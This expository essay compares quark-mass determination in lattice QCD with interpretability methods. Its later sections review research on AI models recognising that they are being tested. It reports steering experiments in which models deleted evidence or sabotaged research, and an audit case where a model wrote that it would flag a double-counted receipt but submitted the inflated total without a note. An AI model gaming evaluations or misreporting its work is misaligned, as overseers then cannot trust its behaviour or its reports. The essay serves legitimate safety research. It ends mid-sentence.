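The assumption that Δ is the same for pions and kaons is rather poor. *FLAG Review 2024* gives an agreed definition of QCD without electromagnetism, in which the charged kaon has a mass of 491.6 MeV. Its charge therefore adds about 2,050 MeV² to its squared mass, instead of the 1,260 MeV² implied by the assumption. Repeating the arithmetic with the review's masses lowers m_u/m_d from 0.56 to 0.51, which closes more than half of the gap to the lattice averages of 0.465 and 0.485.

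### How lattice QCD determines the individual masses

Lattice QCD supplies the missing scale by calculating hadron masses directly from the equations of QCD. Physicists replace continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid, placing the quark fields on its points and the gluon fields on the links between them. A computer samples gluon fields at random, with the probabilities given by QCD, and averages over the sample. The method does not rely on a series in α_s, so it works at the low energies where perturbation theory fails.

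The calculation begins with a guess at its inputs, which are the strength of the force and the bare mass of each quark. Each mass is multiplied by the grid spacing a so that the computer handles only pure numbers, and the spacing in physical units is therefore also unknown at first. Ishikawa and colleagues gave the up and down quarks a common mass, m_ud, which left three unknowns: m_ud, the strange quark mass m_s, and a.

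The next step is to calculate hadron masses from these inputs. The program introduces quarks with the properties of, say, a pion at one moment, and computes how strong the signal is after a time t. The signal is a sum of exponentials,

C(t) = A₀e^(−E₀t) + A₁e^(−E₁t) + …,

in which E₀ is the energy of the lightest state with those properties. The heavier states die away faster, so at late times the rate of decline gives the pion's mass. On the coarsest grid that Ishikawa and colleagues used, the signal fell by a factor of e^(−0.0584) per time step. The spacing was 0.085 femtometres (a femtometre, or fm, is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), which corresponds to an energy of 2,325 MeV, so the pion's mass came out at 0.0584 × 2,325 ≈ 136 MeV.

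Physicists then adjust the inputs until the results match experiment. They need as many measured quantities as there are unknowns. Ishikawa and colleagues used the masses of the pion (135.0 MeV), the kaon (497.6 MeV) and the Ξ (1,314.8 MeV), a relative of the proton with two strange quarks. On the coarsest grid, they had to lower their first guesses for m_ud by only about 1.3% and for m_s by 0.6% to reproduce all three masses.

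The tuned values are still bare masses, which depend on the grid spacing. In the same simulations, the bare strange mass is about 88 MeV at a spacing of 0.085 fm and 82 MeV at 0.041 fm. Physicists have to renormalise these numbers before comparing them with other results. Ishikawa and colleagues did not yet have one of the factors needed to do this, so they published only the ratio m_s/m_ud, in which the factor cancels.

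Herdoíza, Panadero and colleagues (2026), in *Light and strange quark masses with N_f = 2 + 1 Wilson fermions*, carry out the remaining steps. They cannot go straight to MS-bar, which exists only for calculations in 4 − 2ε dimensions. Instead they use an intermediate scheme, the *Schrödinger functional*, which defines the mass by the behaviour of quark and gluon fields in a small box. The size of the box sets the renormalisation scale. Apart from small corrections for the grid spacing,

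m(μ) = [Z_A / Z_P(μ)] · m_bare,

where Z_A and Z_P are factors that earlier simulations had determined.

This gives the masses at a scale of 233 MeV, far too low for a reliable conversion to MS-bar. However, an earlier ALPHA collaboration project had computed the running of the mass numerically up to about 100 GeV by simulating smaller and smaller boxes. At that scale, α_s is small enough for perturbation theory to connect the two schemes reliably.

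Physicists also have to remove the effect of the grid, so they repeat the calculation at several spacings and extrapolate to zero spacing. With the improved equations that both groups use, the leading error is proportional to a², where a is the spacing, so halving the spacing should reduce the error by a factor of four. Ishikawa and colleagues obtained m_s/m_ud = 27.96, 27.80 and 27.76 at spacings of 0.085, 0.063 and 0.041 fm. A straight-line fit in a² gives 27.66 ± 0.10 at zero spacing. Herdoíza and colleagues use five spacings, from 0.085 to 0.038 fm.

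Simulating light quarks takes a lot of computation, so many simulations use quarks that are too heavy and need a further extrapolation to the real pion mass. Herdoíza and colleagues use mostly simulations of this kind, with pion masses as high as about 420 MeV. They fit several formulas for the dependence on the pion mass, average the results with weights based on how well each formula fits, and treat the spread as a systematic error. Ishikawa and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating only very close to the real pion mass.

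The last step is the conversion to MS-bar at 2 GeV. Herdoíza and colleagues report a preliminary precision of 1.8% for m_ud and 1.9% for m_s, with errors 50–60% smaller than in the collaboration's previous calculation. They attribute 53% of the uncertainty in m_ud to the running and the conversion to MS-bar, so exact hadron masses would remove less than half of that uncertainty.

### Separating up from down, and reaching the heavy quarks

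A simulation with equal up and down masses can only give their average. To separate them, physicists use the mass difference between the charged and neutral kaons, as in the chiral calculation. QCD's contribution to this difference is proportional to m_d − m_u at lowest order. Earlier groups took the electromagnetic contribution from other theoretical work, but *FLAG Review 2024* now bases its averages for m_u and m_d only on simulations that calculate that contribution.

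For the charm quark, physicists usually adjust the bare mass until the simulation reproduces the mass of a charmonium state or of a meson with one charm quark. The bottom quark is harder to simulate because it is so heavy. Its mass of 4.18 GeV corresponds to a length of about 0.047 fm, hardly more than the finest grid spacing Ishikawa and colleagues used, so an ordinary grid barely resolves it.

One solution is an effective theory that removes the bottom quark's own mass from the calculation. The simulation then only has to compute the difference between the mass of a meson and the mass of the bottom quark inside it. This difference is about 1 GeV, so a 3% error in it is about 30 MeV, less than 1% of the quark's mass. Other groups use very fine grids, or simulate a range of lighter quarks and extrapolate to the bottom quark's mass.

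*New high-precision b, c, and s masses from pseudoscalar-pseudoscalar correlators* (2025) takes the unusual approach of determining the bottom mass first, then deriving the charm mass from it using a separately calculated ratio of the two. Uncertainty in the grid spacing causes two to three times less error in the bottom mass than in the charm mass, so the bottom quark is the better starting point as long as the grid is fine enough to simulate it accurately.

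### A test as well as a fit

Modellers also choose masses to reproduce hadrons in a quark model, but QCD has very few adjustable parameters, and the same ones apply to every hadron. Once Ishikawa and colleagues had used the pion, the kaon and the Ξ to fix their three unknowns, they could calculate other hadron masses with nothing left to adjust and compare them with experiment.

The comparison requires some care, since real particles feel electromagnetism and real up and down quarks have different masses. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore tried two conventions for the experimental values. Convention A mostly uses neutral particles, while convention B averages over charged and neutral ones. The choice also affects the inputs: in B the kaon mass is 494.6 MeV and the Ξ mass 1,318.3 MeV. These are the results at zero grid spacing, in MeV:

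| Particle | A: calculated | A: experiment | B: calculated | B: experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleon (proton or neutron) | 939.2 ± 10.8 | 939.6 | 948.7 ± 11.2 | 938.9 |
| Λ | 1,110.5 ± 3.7 | 1,115.7 | 1,116.2 ± 4.4 | 1,115.7 |
| Σ | 1,193.3 ± 3.6 | 1,192.6 | 1,199.5 ± 4.0 | 1,193.2 |

The largest disagreement, for the Σ in convention B, is 1.6 times the uncertainty. A wrong theory could have reproduced the three inputs by adjusting its three parameters, but it would have been unlikely to predict the other three masses to within about 1%.

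These masses test the strange quark mass better than they test m_ud. The Λ and the Σ each contain a strange quark. Based on the sensitivities that Ishikawa and colleagues report, a strange mass 10% too high would lower the calculated Λ mass by an estimated 9 MeV, more than twice its uncertainty. The same relative error in m_ud would change it by only about 2 MeV, too little to notice. The agreement therefore supports QCD and the strange mass, but provides little evidence about whether m_ud is right.

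A better check on m_ud is to determine it from different hadrons. According to *FLAG Review 2024*, the ETM collaboration extracted quark masses once from mesons and once from baryons (three-quark particles such as the proton), and the results agreed within their errors. The values from mesons are higher than the review's average, but they also required a much larger extrapolation to zero grid spacing, which may explain the difference.

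Not every prediction in the 2026 calculation succeeds. The pion's *decay constant*, which governs how quickly a charged pion decays, comes out at 128.4 ± 0.7 MeV in convention A, below the experimental value of 130.5 MeV by nearly three times the uncertainty. Convention B gives 129.6 ± 0.9 MeV, which is low by about one times the uncertainty. Both results come from the same simulations, so how physicists define a world without electromagnetism now matters at the 1% level.

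Some masses are also hard to calculate. The Δ, for example, decays almost immediately into a nucleon and a pion, so its signal does not settle into the simple exponential of a stable particle. Ishikawa and colleagues did not try to extract its mass. They also gave up on extracting the mass of the Ω, which is stable under the strong force, because its signal kept drifting downwards. QCD in principle predicts every hadron mass from the same few parameters, but physicists can test those predictions only where they can control the calculation.

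### Sum rules

Sum rules provide quark masses without a grid. They combine perturbation theory with the rate at which collisions or decays produce hadrons. For the charm quark, experimenters collide electrons with positrons and measure the ratio R of hadron production to muon production at each squared energy s.

Near the threshold for producing charm quarks, R has sharp peaks at the charmonium states, which perturbation theory cannot describe. A weighted average over a wide range of energies smooths out the peaks. For the part of R that comes from charm quarks, theorists can calculate the average:

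∫ R_c(s)/sⁿ⁺¹ ds = (9/4) Q_c² Cₙ / (4m_c²)ⁿ.

Here Q_c = 2/3 is the charm quark's charge and Cₙ is a series in α_s. Physicists measure the left side and calculate Cₙ, so the only unknown is m_c. For n = 1 the average is proportional to 1/m_c², so a 2% error in the data causes only a 1% error in the mass.

The equation holds because a single mathematical function describes both sides. Its values at the energies where hadrons appear determine its values elsewhere, including far from those energies, where perturbation theory works. Barnett and colleagues explain the same idea for decays of the tau, a heavy relative of the electron. Theorists replace an integral over the measured energies with one around a large circle in the complex plane. Perturbation theory still fails where the circle meets the measured energies, but the weighting factor (1 − s/m_τ²)² is zero at that point, which suppresses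 the error.

The main weakness of this method is that theorists have to cut off the series. Barnett and colleagues point out that several procedures for extracting the mass, all equally valid in theory, give different answers. For charm, the answers differ by much more than the few MeV of error suggested by how fast the terms shrink. They estimate the resulting error at about 20 MeV for charm and 25 MeV for bottom, and enlarge the published uncertainties accordingly.

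With those larger errors, the non-lattice methods give m_c = 1.280 ± 0.025 GeV, and Barnett and colleagues calculate a lattice average of 1.275 ± 0.009 GeV. The agreement is valuable because an error from the lattice would not affect the sum rules. However, some lattice groups calculate the weighted averages on the lattice instead of measuring them and then use the same series in α_s, so the weaknesses of that series affect their results too.

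Physicists also use sum rules for the light quarks, but lattice results are usually more precise.

### Current values

*FLAG Review 2024* gives separate averages for simulations with and without charm quarks among the short-lived quark pairs that form inside hadrons. The table compares these averages with the values in *Quarks*. All are MS-bar masses, given at a scale of 2 GeV for the three light quarks.

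| Quark | FLAG, with charm pairs | FLAG, without charm pairs | *Quarks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up (MeV) | 2.14 ± 0.08 | 2.27 ± 0.09 | 2.16 ± 0.07 |
| Down (MeV) | 4.70 ± 0.05 | 4.67 ± 0.09 | 4.70 ± 0.07 |
| Strange (MeV) | 93.46 ± 0.58 | 92.4 ± 1.0 | 93.5 ± 0.8 |
| Charm at 3 GeV (GeV) | 0.989 ± 0.010 | 0.991 ± 0.006 | – |
| Charm at its own scale (GeV) | – | – | 1.273 ± 0.005 |
| Bottom at its own scale (GeV) | 4.200 ± 0.014 | 4.171 ± 0.020 | 4.183 ± 0.007 |

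The errors in the last column are 90% confidence ranges, whereas the FLAG errors are one standard deviation, or about 68%. Converted to one standard deviation, the last column's errors would be about 40% smaller, for example ±0.04 MeV for the up quark. The charm values also agree, since 1.273 GeV at the quark's own scale corresponds to 0.985 GeV at a scale of 3 GeV. The top quark is missing because it forms no hadrons, and physicists determine its mass from its decay products and production rate.

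The preliminary 2026 results from Herdoíza and colleagues agree with the FLAG averages for m_ud and m_s. The 2026 ratio m_s/m_ud from Ishikawa and colleagues is 27.66 ± 0.10 in convention A and 27.32 ± 0.14 in convention B, compared with FLAG averages of 27.23 ± 0.08 and 27.42 ± 0.12. *Reviews, Tables & Plots* (Takahashi, 2026) marks most chapters of the 2026 *Review of Particle Physics* as revised, but not the one on quark masses.

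The up quark mass has the largest relative error, nearly 4%, compared with about 0.3% for the bottom quark. The up quark's error is large because its mass contributes very little to the mass of any hadron, and because the value depends heavily on subtracting electromagnetic effects correctly.

The lattice values also determine B, the constant that the chiral formulas leave unknown. With m_u + m_d ≈ 6.85 MeV, the neutral pion mass gives B = 18,220/6.85 ≈ 2,660 MeV. Because B is so large, quarks with masses of a few MeV can produce a pion of 135 MeV. Like the quark masses, B depends on the scheme and scale, but the product B(m_u + m_d) does not.

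### Is the up quark massless?

The value of m_u matters for a long-standing puzzle called the *strong CP problem*. Ai (2026), in *Status of the strong CP problem*, explains that the general form of the QCD Lagrangian contains one more term than physicists usually write:

θ (g²/32π²) G·G̃,

where g is the strength of the strong force, G is the gluon field, G̃ is a rearranged version of it and θ is an angle. This term would make the strong force violate CP symmetry, meaning that its effects would change if one swapped particles for antiparticles and viewed them in a mirror. The quark masses can contribute to the same effect, because each may carry an angle α of its own. Only the total counts:

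θ̄ = θ + α_u + α_d + α_s.

If θ̄ were not zero, a neutron should have a slight separation of positive and negative charge, known as an electric dipole moment. Experiments show that any such moment is smaller than about 10⁻²⁶ e·cm, where e is the elementary charge, which implies that θ̄ is below about 10⁻¹⁰. θ̄ is an angle that could have any value, and nothing in the theory explains why it should be so close to zero.

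A massless up quark would explain why the strong force shows no sign of CP violation. Physicists can redefine the up quark's field in a way that adds 2β to α_u and subtracts 2β from θ, for any angle β. Normally this leaves θ̄ unchanged, because the sum of α_u and θ stays the same. But if m_u is zero, α_u is the angle of zero and has no physical effect, so physicists could choose β to remove θ̄ completely. The strong force would then conserve CP.

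The pion and kaon masses count against a massless up quark. If the up quark were massless, the lowest-order formulas would make the charged kaon about 17 MeV lighter than the neutral one, but the measured difference is 3.9 MeV. This argument was never conclusive, because second-order terms in chiral perturbation theory can have the same effect on the meson masses as an up quark mass. *Light Quarks (u, d, s)* (Navas, 2024) still mentions suggestions in the literature that the up quark could be essentially massless.

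Lattice QCD does not depend on that expansion in the same way, since it calculates the mesons directly from the quark masses. Barnett and colleagues combine the lattice results into m_u = 2.20 ± 0.07 MeV, more than 30 times its error from zero. The two FLAG averages are about 27 and 25 times their errors from zero. These multiples do not translate directly into probabilities, because an overlooked systematic error could be larger than the quoted one. Barnett and colleagues note that two of the results behind their average disagree by about two standard deviations. But a massless up quark would be plausible only if the true error were more than ten times the stated one, and the calculations disagree by far less than that.

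Physicists have therefore largely abandoned this solution. Ai discusses the main alternatives, such as a new particle called the axion, and recent arguments that θ̄ may have no observable effect.

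## Inferring what an AI model represents

Interpretability researchers have no equation that links a model's behaviour to what it represents, so they rely on four main methods: probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal alignment, which tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. All four require choices that affect the result, much as the choice of renormalisation scheme affects the value of a quark mass.

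### Probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the language of a text. The researcher runs the model on French and English texts and records the activations at one layer. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and compute a list of activations for each token. The researcher therefore uses the activations for one token, often the last, or averages them over several. Each text then has a list of numbers a and a label y, which is 1 for French and 0 for English.

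A common type of probe estimates the probability that a text is French as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · a + b))).

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b to minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

a sum over all the texts that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The language model itself does not change. A simpler probe uses the difference between the two averages,

v = mean(a for French) − mean(a for English),

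and gives each new text the score v · a.

Researchers then test the probe on texts it was not trained on. They often report the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen French text scores higher than a randomly chosen English one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* dates the peak of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as grammatical categories and sentence length from a layer's activations.

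### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that the researcher has thought of and can illustrate with examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has an *encoder*, which turns the activations a into a much longer list f, and a *decoder*, which tries to rebuild a from f:

f = ReLU(W(a − c) + b)

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

W, b and c are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each dᵢ is the learned direction for feature i, usually of length 1, and fᵢ measures how active that feature is. The list a might have 4,000 entries and f might have 64,000.

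Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Another version, called *top-k*, has no penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest values, perhaps 50 of them, and sets the rest to zero.

The resulting directions have no labels. A researcher or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and may also check which output tokens its direction makes more likely.

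The sparsity rule influences which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose a model represents a car's make and colour along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate features add 2λ to the penalty. A single feature for "red Ferrari", pointing halfway between the two directions, rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2 and adds only 1.41λ. Top-k also favours the combined feature, because it takes up one of the k places instead of two. With ten makes and ten colours, a small dictionary might therefore contain 20 features, one for each make and each colour, and a large one 100, one for each combination, although the model is the same.

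### Circuit discovery

Circuit discovery traces a behaviour through the network. A standard technique is *activation patching*, which uses two prompts with different answers. For example, a model should complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". Models give every possible next token a score, so the researcher can measure

m = score(Paris) − score(Rome).

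The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the France prompt, save its activations and calculate m_France.
2. Run it on the Italy prompt and calculate m_Italy.
3. Run the Italy prompt again, but replace the output of one component with its saved output from the France prompt. This gives m_patched.
4. Calculate how much of the difference the replacement restores: R = (m_patched − m_Italy) / (m_France − m_Italy).

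If m is 4 for France, −4 for Italy and 2 after the patch, then R = 6/8 = 75%. The researcher repeats this for every component and keeps the ones with a large effect.

The next step is usually *ablation*, which means disabling a component by setting its output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. The researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. More than one circuit may pass this test.

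### Causal alignment

Patching can show where a calculation happens without showing what the calculation is. In causal alignment, the researcher begins with a complete algorithm and a proposal about which activations hold each of its variables. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. An *interchange intervention* tests this as follows:

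- On the input 1, 2, 3, the algorithm computes S = 3 and answers 6.
- On the input 4, 5, 6, it computes S = 9.
- If S = 9 replaces S = 3 in the first calculation, the answer should become 9 + 3 = 12.

The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold S from one run to the other. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. It must be compared with chance, because on a task with two equally likely answers, even a wrong algorithm may agree with the network half the time.

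A model may represent a variable as a combination of many activations, so researchers often train a rotation of the activation space to find the directions that give the highest accuracy. They then have to test those directions on swaps that weren't used in training, for the same reason that they test a probe on new texts.

This method is the closest of the four to a test in lattice QCD, because the algorithm predicts an exact answer before anyone runs the network. But the method requires an algorithm, and although researchers can write one down for addition, nobody has a complete one for noticing deception or recognising a test.

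### Choices and conversions

| Method | What the analyst chooses | Known conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Layer, token, examples, training rule, threshold | Between some training rules, under strong assumptions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Layer, training text, dictionary size, λ or k, random starting weights | The scale of each feature only |
| Circuit discovery | Components, prompts, ablation type, metric, cut-off | Between ablation types, if all later steps are linear |
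| Causal alignment | Algorithm, layer, number of directions, permitted mappings | None in general |

The conversion for probes relates the two types described above. If the activations for French and English form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best linear probe is

w = C⁻¹v,

where C describes how the activations vary together within each group. No such formula connects probes at different layers. The network's weights determine exactly how each layer's activations produce the next layer's, but this calculation is nonlinear. A single direction at layer 20 therefore need not correspond to any single direction at layer 21.

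Ablation has the same difficulty. Suppose a component's output is 6 on a certain prompt and 5 on average. Setting it to zero (zero-ablation) changes it by 6, and setting it to the average (mean-ablation) changes it by 1. Zero-ablation would have six times the effect of mean-ablation if the network were linear, but real networks are nonlinear, so the ratio could be almost anything.

Physicists can compare two quark masses by converting them to the same scheme. But if two sparse autoencoders produce different dictionaries, no calculation can show whether the dictionaries describe the same thing in different ways or one of them is wrong. Researchers have to repeat the analysis with other settings and see what changes, which they can do as often as their computing budget allows.

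### The claim that a model represents being tested

Developers test AI models in invented scenarios, for example by giving a model access to a company's files and a chance to delete incriminating evidence. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results overstate how safely it behaves in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* calls this *verbalised evaluation awareness* and describes experiments to find out whether the model also has an internal representation of being tested.

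Verbalised awareness is fairly easy to define, because people or a classifier can look for it in the text. The researchers had no single definition of the internal version. They chose 14 directions in activation space that they had some reason to link to it, ten from a sparse autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts.

To find the first few autoencoder features, the researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and looked for features that had become more active on the test scenarios. In the main set of scenarios, known as honeypots, a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased the most. The researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. However, the ten largest increases also included features for word fragments, structured documents and JavaScript code. From the various scenarios,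 the researchers picked four features that fitted their hypothesis: fake content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. None of these labels means "I am being tested". The researchers found six more features by less systematic methods, such as checking which were active when the model mentioned a test.

The four remaining directions came from subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. For "Testing vs. Conversation", one sentence described the AI as being tested through a simulated conversation with a user, and the other described it as having a conversation with a user. These two sentences were the detector's entire training set, so any other difference between them, such as their length or the idea of simulation, also contributes to the direction.

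### What steering changed

The researchers then *steered* the model by subtracting a multiple of one direction from its activations at every token. They adjusted the strength by trial and error, to get a visible effect without making the model produce nonsense. The table shows how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence:

| Scenarios | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
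|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength, which reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. If they ran each random feature on all 100 prompts, none of the 1,000 control responses contained a misaligned action, so a rate of eight or nine in 100 is very unlikely to be chance. The research sabotage result is much weaker, since 2% of 50 prompts is one response.

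The control works better for the autoencoder features than for the four directions from prompt pairs, whose strengths varied. Anthropic improved on this in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which used control directions from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Of four directions intended to capture evaluation awareness, only "Testing vs. Conversation" led to a clear increase in misaligned behaviour, and the other three had much smaller effects. If all four measured the same property, their effects would probably be more alike.

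It is also unclear why steering makes the model behave worse. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic considers whether some directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks this unlikely because the prompts and labels do not refer to good or bad conduct. Steering may also damage the model's reasoning, but one response suggests that this is not the whole explanation. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the company's policy, so it had understood the rule.

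The Opus 4.6 card also raises the possibility that wondering about tests is part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. A generally less suspicious model would then be more willing to help with harmful requests, whether or not it thought it was being tested. The steering experiments do not rule out this explanation.

### How well the detectors work

Because steering interferes with the model, Anthropic also tested whether the features matter in ordinary operation. Researchers collected ten responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. The four original features distinguished modestly between responses that mentioned a test and those that did not. Among responses that did not mention one, the features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. Predictions based on activations from the prompts alone were weaker still. The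 researchers concluded that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the variation in behaviour.

These experiments compared responses to tests with one another. A detector of "being tested" should also separate tests from real use, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 examines this. The researchers combined three probes based on differences between prompts and calculated the probability that a test transcript would score higher than a transcript of real coding work. They also asked the model itself to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The two measures disagreed:

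| Type of test | Probes distinguish it from real use? | Model's own ratings distinguish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented scenario, simulated tools | Yes | Yes |
| Invented scenario, real coding tools | Better than for scenarios based on real work | No |
| Scenario based on real work | No | Yes |

Anthropic traces the discrepancy to the real transcripts used for comparison, some of which came from other models. Those transcripts scored higher than Sonnet 5's own on the probes but lower on the ratings. Anthropic also warns in the card that probes may pick up irrelevant concepts.

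Work on openly available models gives a better idea of what those concepts might be. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six sets of examples, and chose the best layer for each set by its AUROC on a separate benchmark. This selection somewhat inflates the chosen probes' scores on that benchmark, but the paper also tested the six probes further and compared them with random probes and with simple rules based on prompt length. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method on other models, and sets the threshold for classifying a prompt as a test on the same data used for scoring. This would inflate the probes' accuracy at that threshold, but it does not affect the AUROC, which needs no threshold.

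*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the best probe in each of six models had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it ranks a test prompt above an ordinary one more than seven times out of ten. But the test prompts came from benchmarks, such as collections of maths problems, and the ordinary ones from real conversations with chatbots, so the two sets differ in much more than purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines this problem by rewriting prompts into different formats and matching their lengths. It concludes that such probes may respond to the layout of a benchmark, in which case their accuracy would exaggerate how much the model understands about its situation. The study covers only linear probes and a single model with eight billion weights, but the problem it identifies affects any detector trained on ordinary benchmarks.

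The six-model study also found that the probe scores were only weakly related to what the models wrote. A second model, acting as judge, found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of responses, and the correlation between its ratings and the probe scores was below 0.19. The models may often recognise tests without mentioning it, or the probes may detect something else. Steering along the probe's direction made the models mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection with the concept, though it may be more strongly connected with exam-like formatting.

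In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by creating a model whose behaviour they understood in advance. They trained it to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to Python code during evaluations. When they steered it with a direction taken from the model before this training, it wrote code as it would in real use. This is good evidence that steering can suppress a response to being tested, but it does not show that the same direction captures what a commercial model has learned without such deliberate training.

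More recent methods translate activations into sentences. In the Opus 4.6 study, Anthropic used a language model called an activation oracle to interpret 50 random tokens from each response to a blackmail scenario. It counted the model as aware of the test if any of the 50 interpretations mentioned one. By this measure, awareness was very common, and steering reduced but did not eliminate it. But this measure can overstate awareness. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of responses would be counted as aware even if none were.

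Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a more specific example, in which the model was auditing expenses and noticed that it might count one receipt twice. It wrote that it would add a note, while the translation of its activations included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report contained the double-counted total and no note, and the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The translation fits the behaviour better than the model's written reasoning does. The researchers had looked for such discrepancies in transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so the example is weak evidence of how common they are. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested the same model, wrote in the card that it remains unclear whether models can act on evaluation awareness without verbalising it, though some evidence suggests they can.

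Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of tests grew during training and influences some of its behaviour, even when the model does not mention a test. The company said it did not understand the mechanism, and that being in a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The experiments firmly support the narrower conclusion that suppressing certain directions makes the model mention tests less and, in some scenarios, behave worse. Whether those directions represent "being tested" or a broader suspicion that something is fake depends on the labels.

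### Are features the real units of computation?

The labels matter so much because researchers treat directions as units with their own meanings. Steering experiments give good support to a weak form of this idea, that some properties correspond to directions. The strong form is that the network's whole computation consists of operations on features, each with its own direction and a meaning people can understand. The Circuits research programme, which began in 2020, took a similar view. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it described neural networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. If the strong form is correct, a complete list of features would fully describe a model, and researchers could search the list for anything dangerous.

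One objection is that programs need internal variables that correspond to nothing in their input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter. Reading the texts on which a "counter" feature is most active would probably not reveal its purpose, which depends on the rest of the program. Supporters can reply that the counter could still have its own direction. Directions could then still be the units of computation, but people could not expect to understand each one separately.

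A more serious objection is that a system can behave according to a rule without representing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early, although no part of the program contained that instruction. A language model might likewise behave differently in tests because of many small reactions to odd details, without having a direction that represents "this is a test". Either this or a poor choice of features would explain why Anthropic's features predicted behaviour so weakly.

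In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the attempt to explain AI models from their smallest parts. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking individual molecules. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture what the model does, especially in the rare cases that matter most for safety. They also point to a poor track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but these components explained less when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

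Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns across many neurons and use them to monitor and steer the model. They support this with advice from the quark theorist Murray Gell-Mann to work "at the level of most invariances".

The argument from complexity is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against narrow claims. Physicists cannot predict the weather from quarks, but that is no reason to doubt the mass of the strange quark. The track record has also improved somewhat since the article appeared. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, researchers found features for fake content using a sparse autoencoder that no one had trained to look for them, and Anthropic now recommends examining model internals as a standard part of safety testing before release. Yet the directions from prompt pairs, which are close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, worked about as well as the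 autoencoder features in the steering experiments. They also have the same main weakness, which is that someone still has to decide what each direction means.

A steering result can be useful even if the strong form is false, because it depends only on what the chosen direction does. Claims that something is absent require much stronger assumptions. Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during Sonnet 4.5's training. This would be strong evidence against hidden deception if the autoencoder had captured everything the model represents, but nobody has shown that it did, and Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight".

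## Checking whether the evidence allows only one answer

A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, fixes its value uniquely. This is different from knowing the value precisely. If an experiment measures only the sum of two numbers and finds 10, the numbers could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and measuring the sum more precisely will not show which. Similarly, doubling every quark mass and halving B changes none of the predictions of the lowest-order meson formulas, so those formulas cannot fix the masses themselves. They do fix the ratios of the masses, but at the next level of accuracy the ratios are not identifiable either.

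### A massless up quark that fits the meson data

The lowest-order ratio m_u/m_d = 0.56 appears to rule out a massless up quark. But the second-order terms come with new constants that chiral perturbation theory does not predict, so physicists have to fit them to data as well. David Kaplan and Aneesh Manohar found that this leaves room to change the quark masses. Barnett and colleagues give the replacement as

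m_u → m_u + λ m_d m_s

m_d → m_d + λ m_u m_s

m_s → m_s + λ m_u m_d,

where λ can be any number. At second order, all observables stay the same. Chiral perturbation theory relies only on the symmetry of QCD, and under that symmetry the product m_d·m_s behaves just as m_u does.

To make the up quark massless, λ must be −2.20/(4.69 × 92.74) = −0.0051 per MeV. The masses then change as follows:

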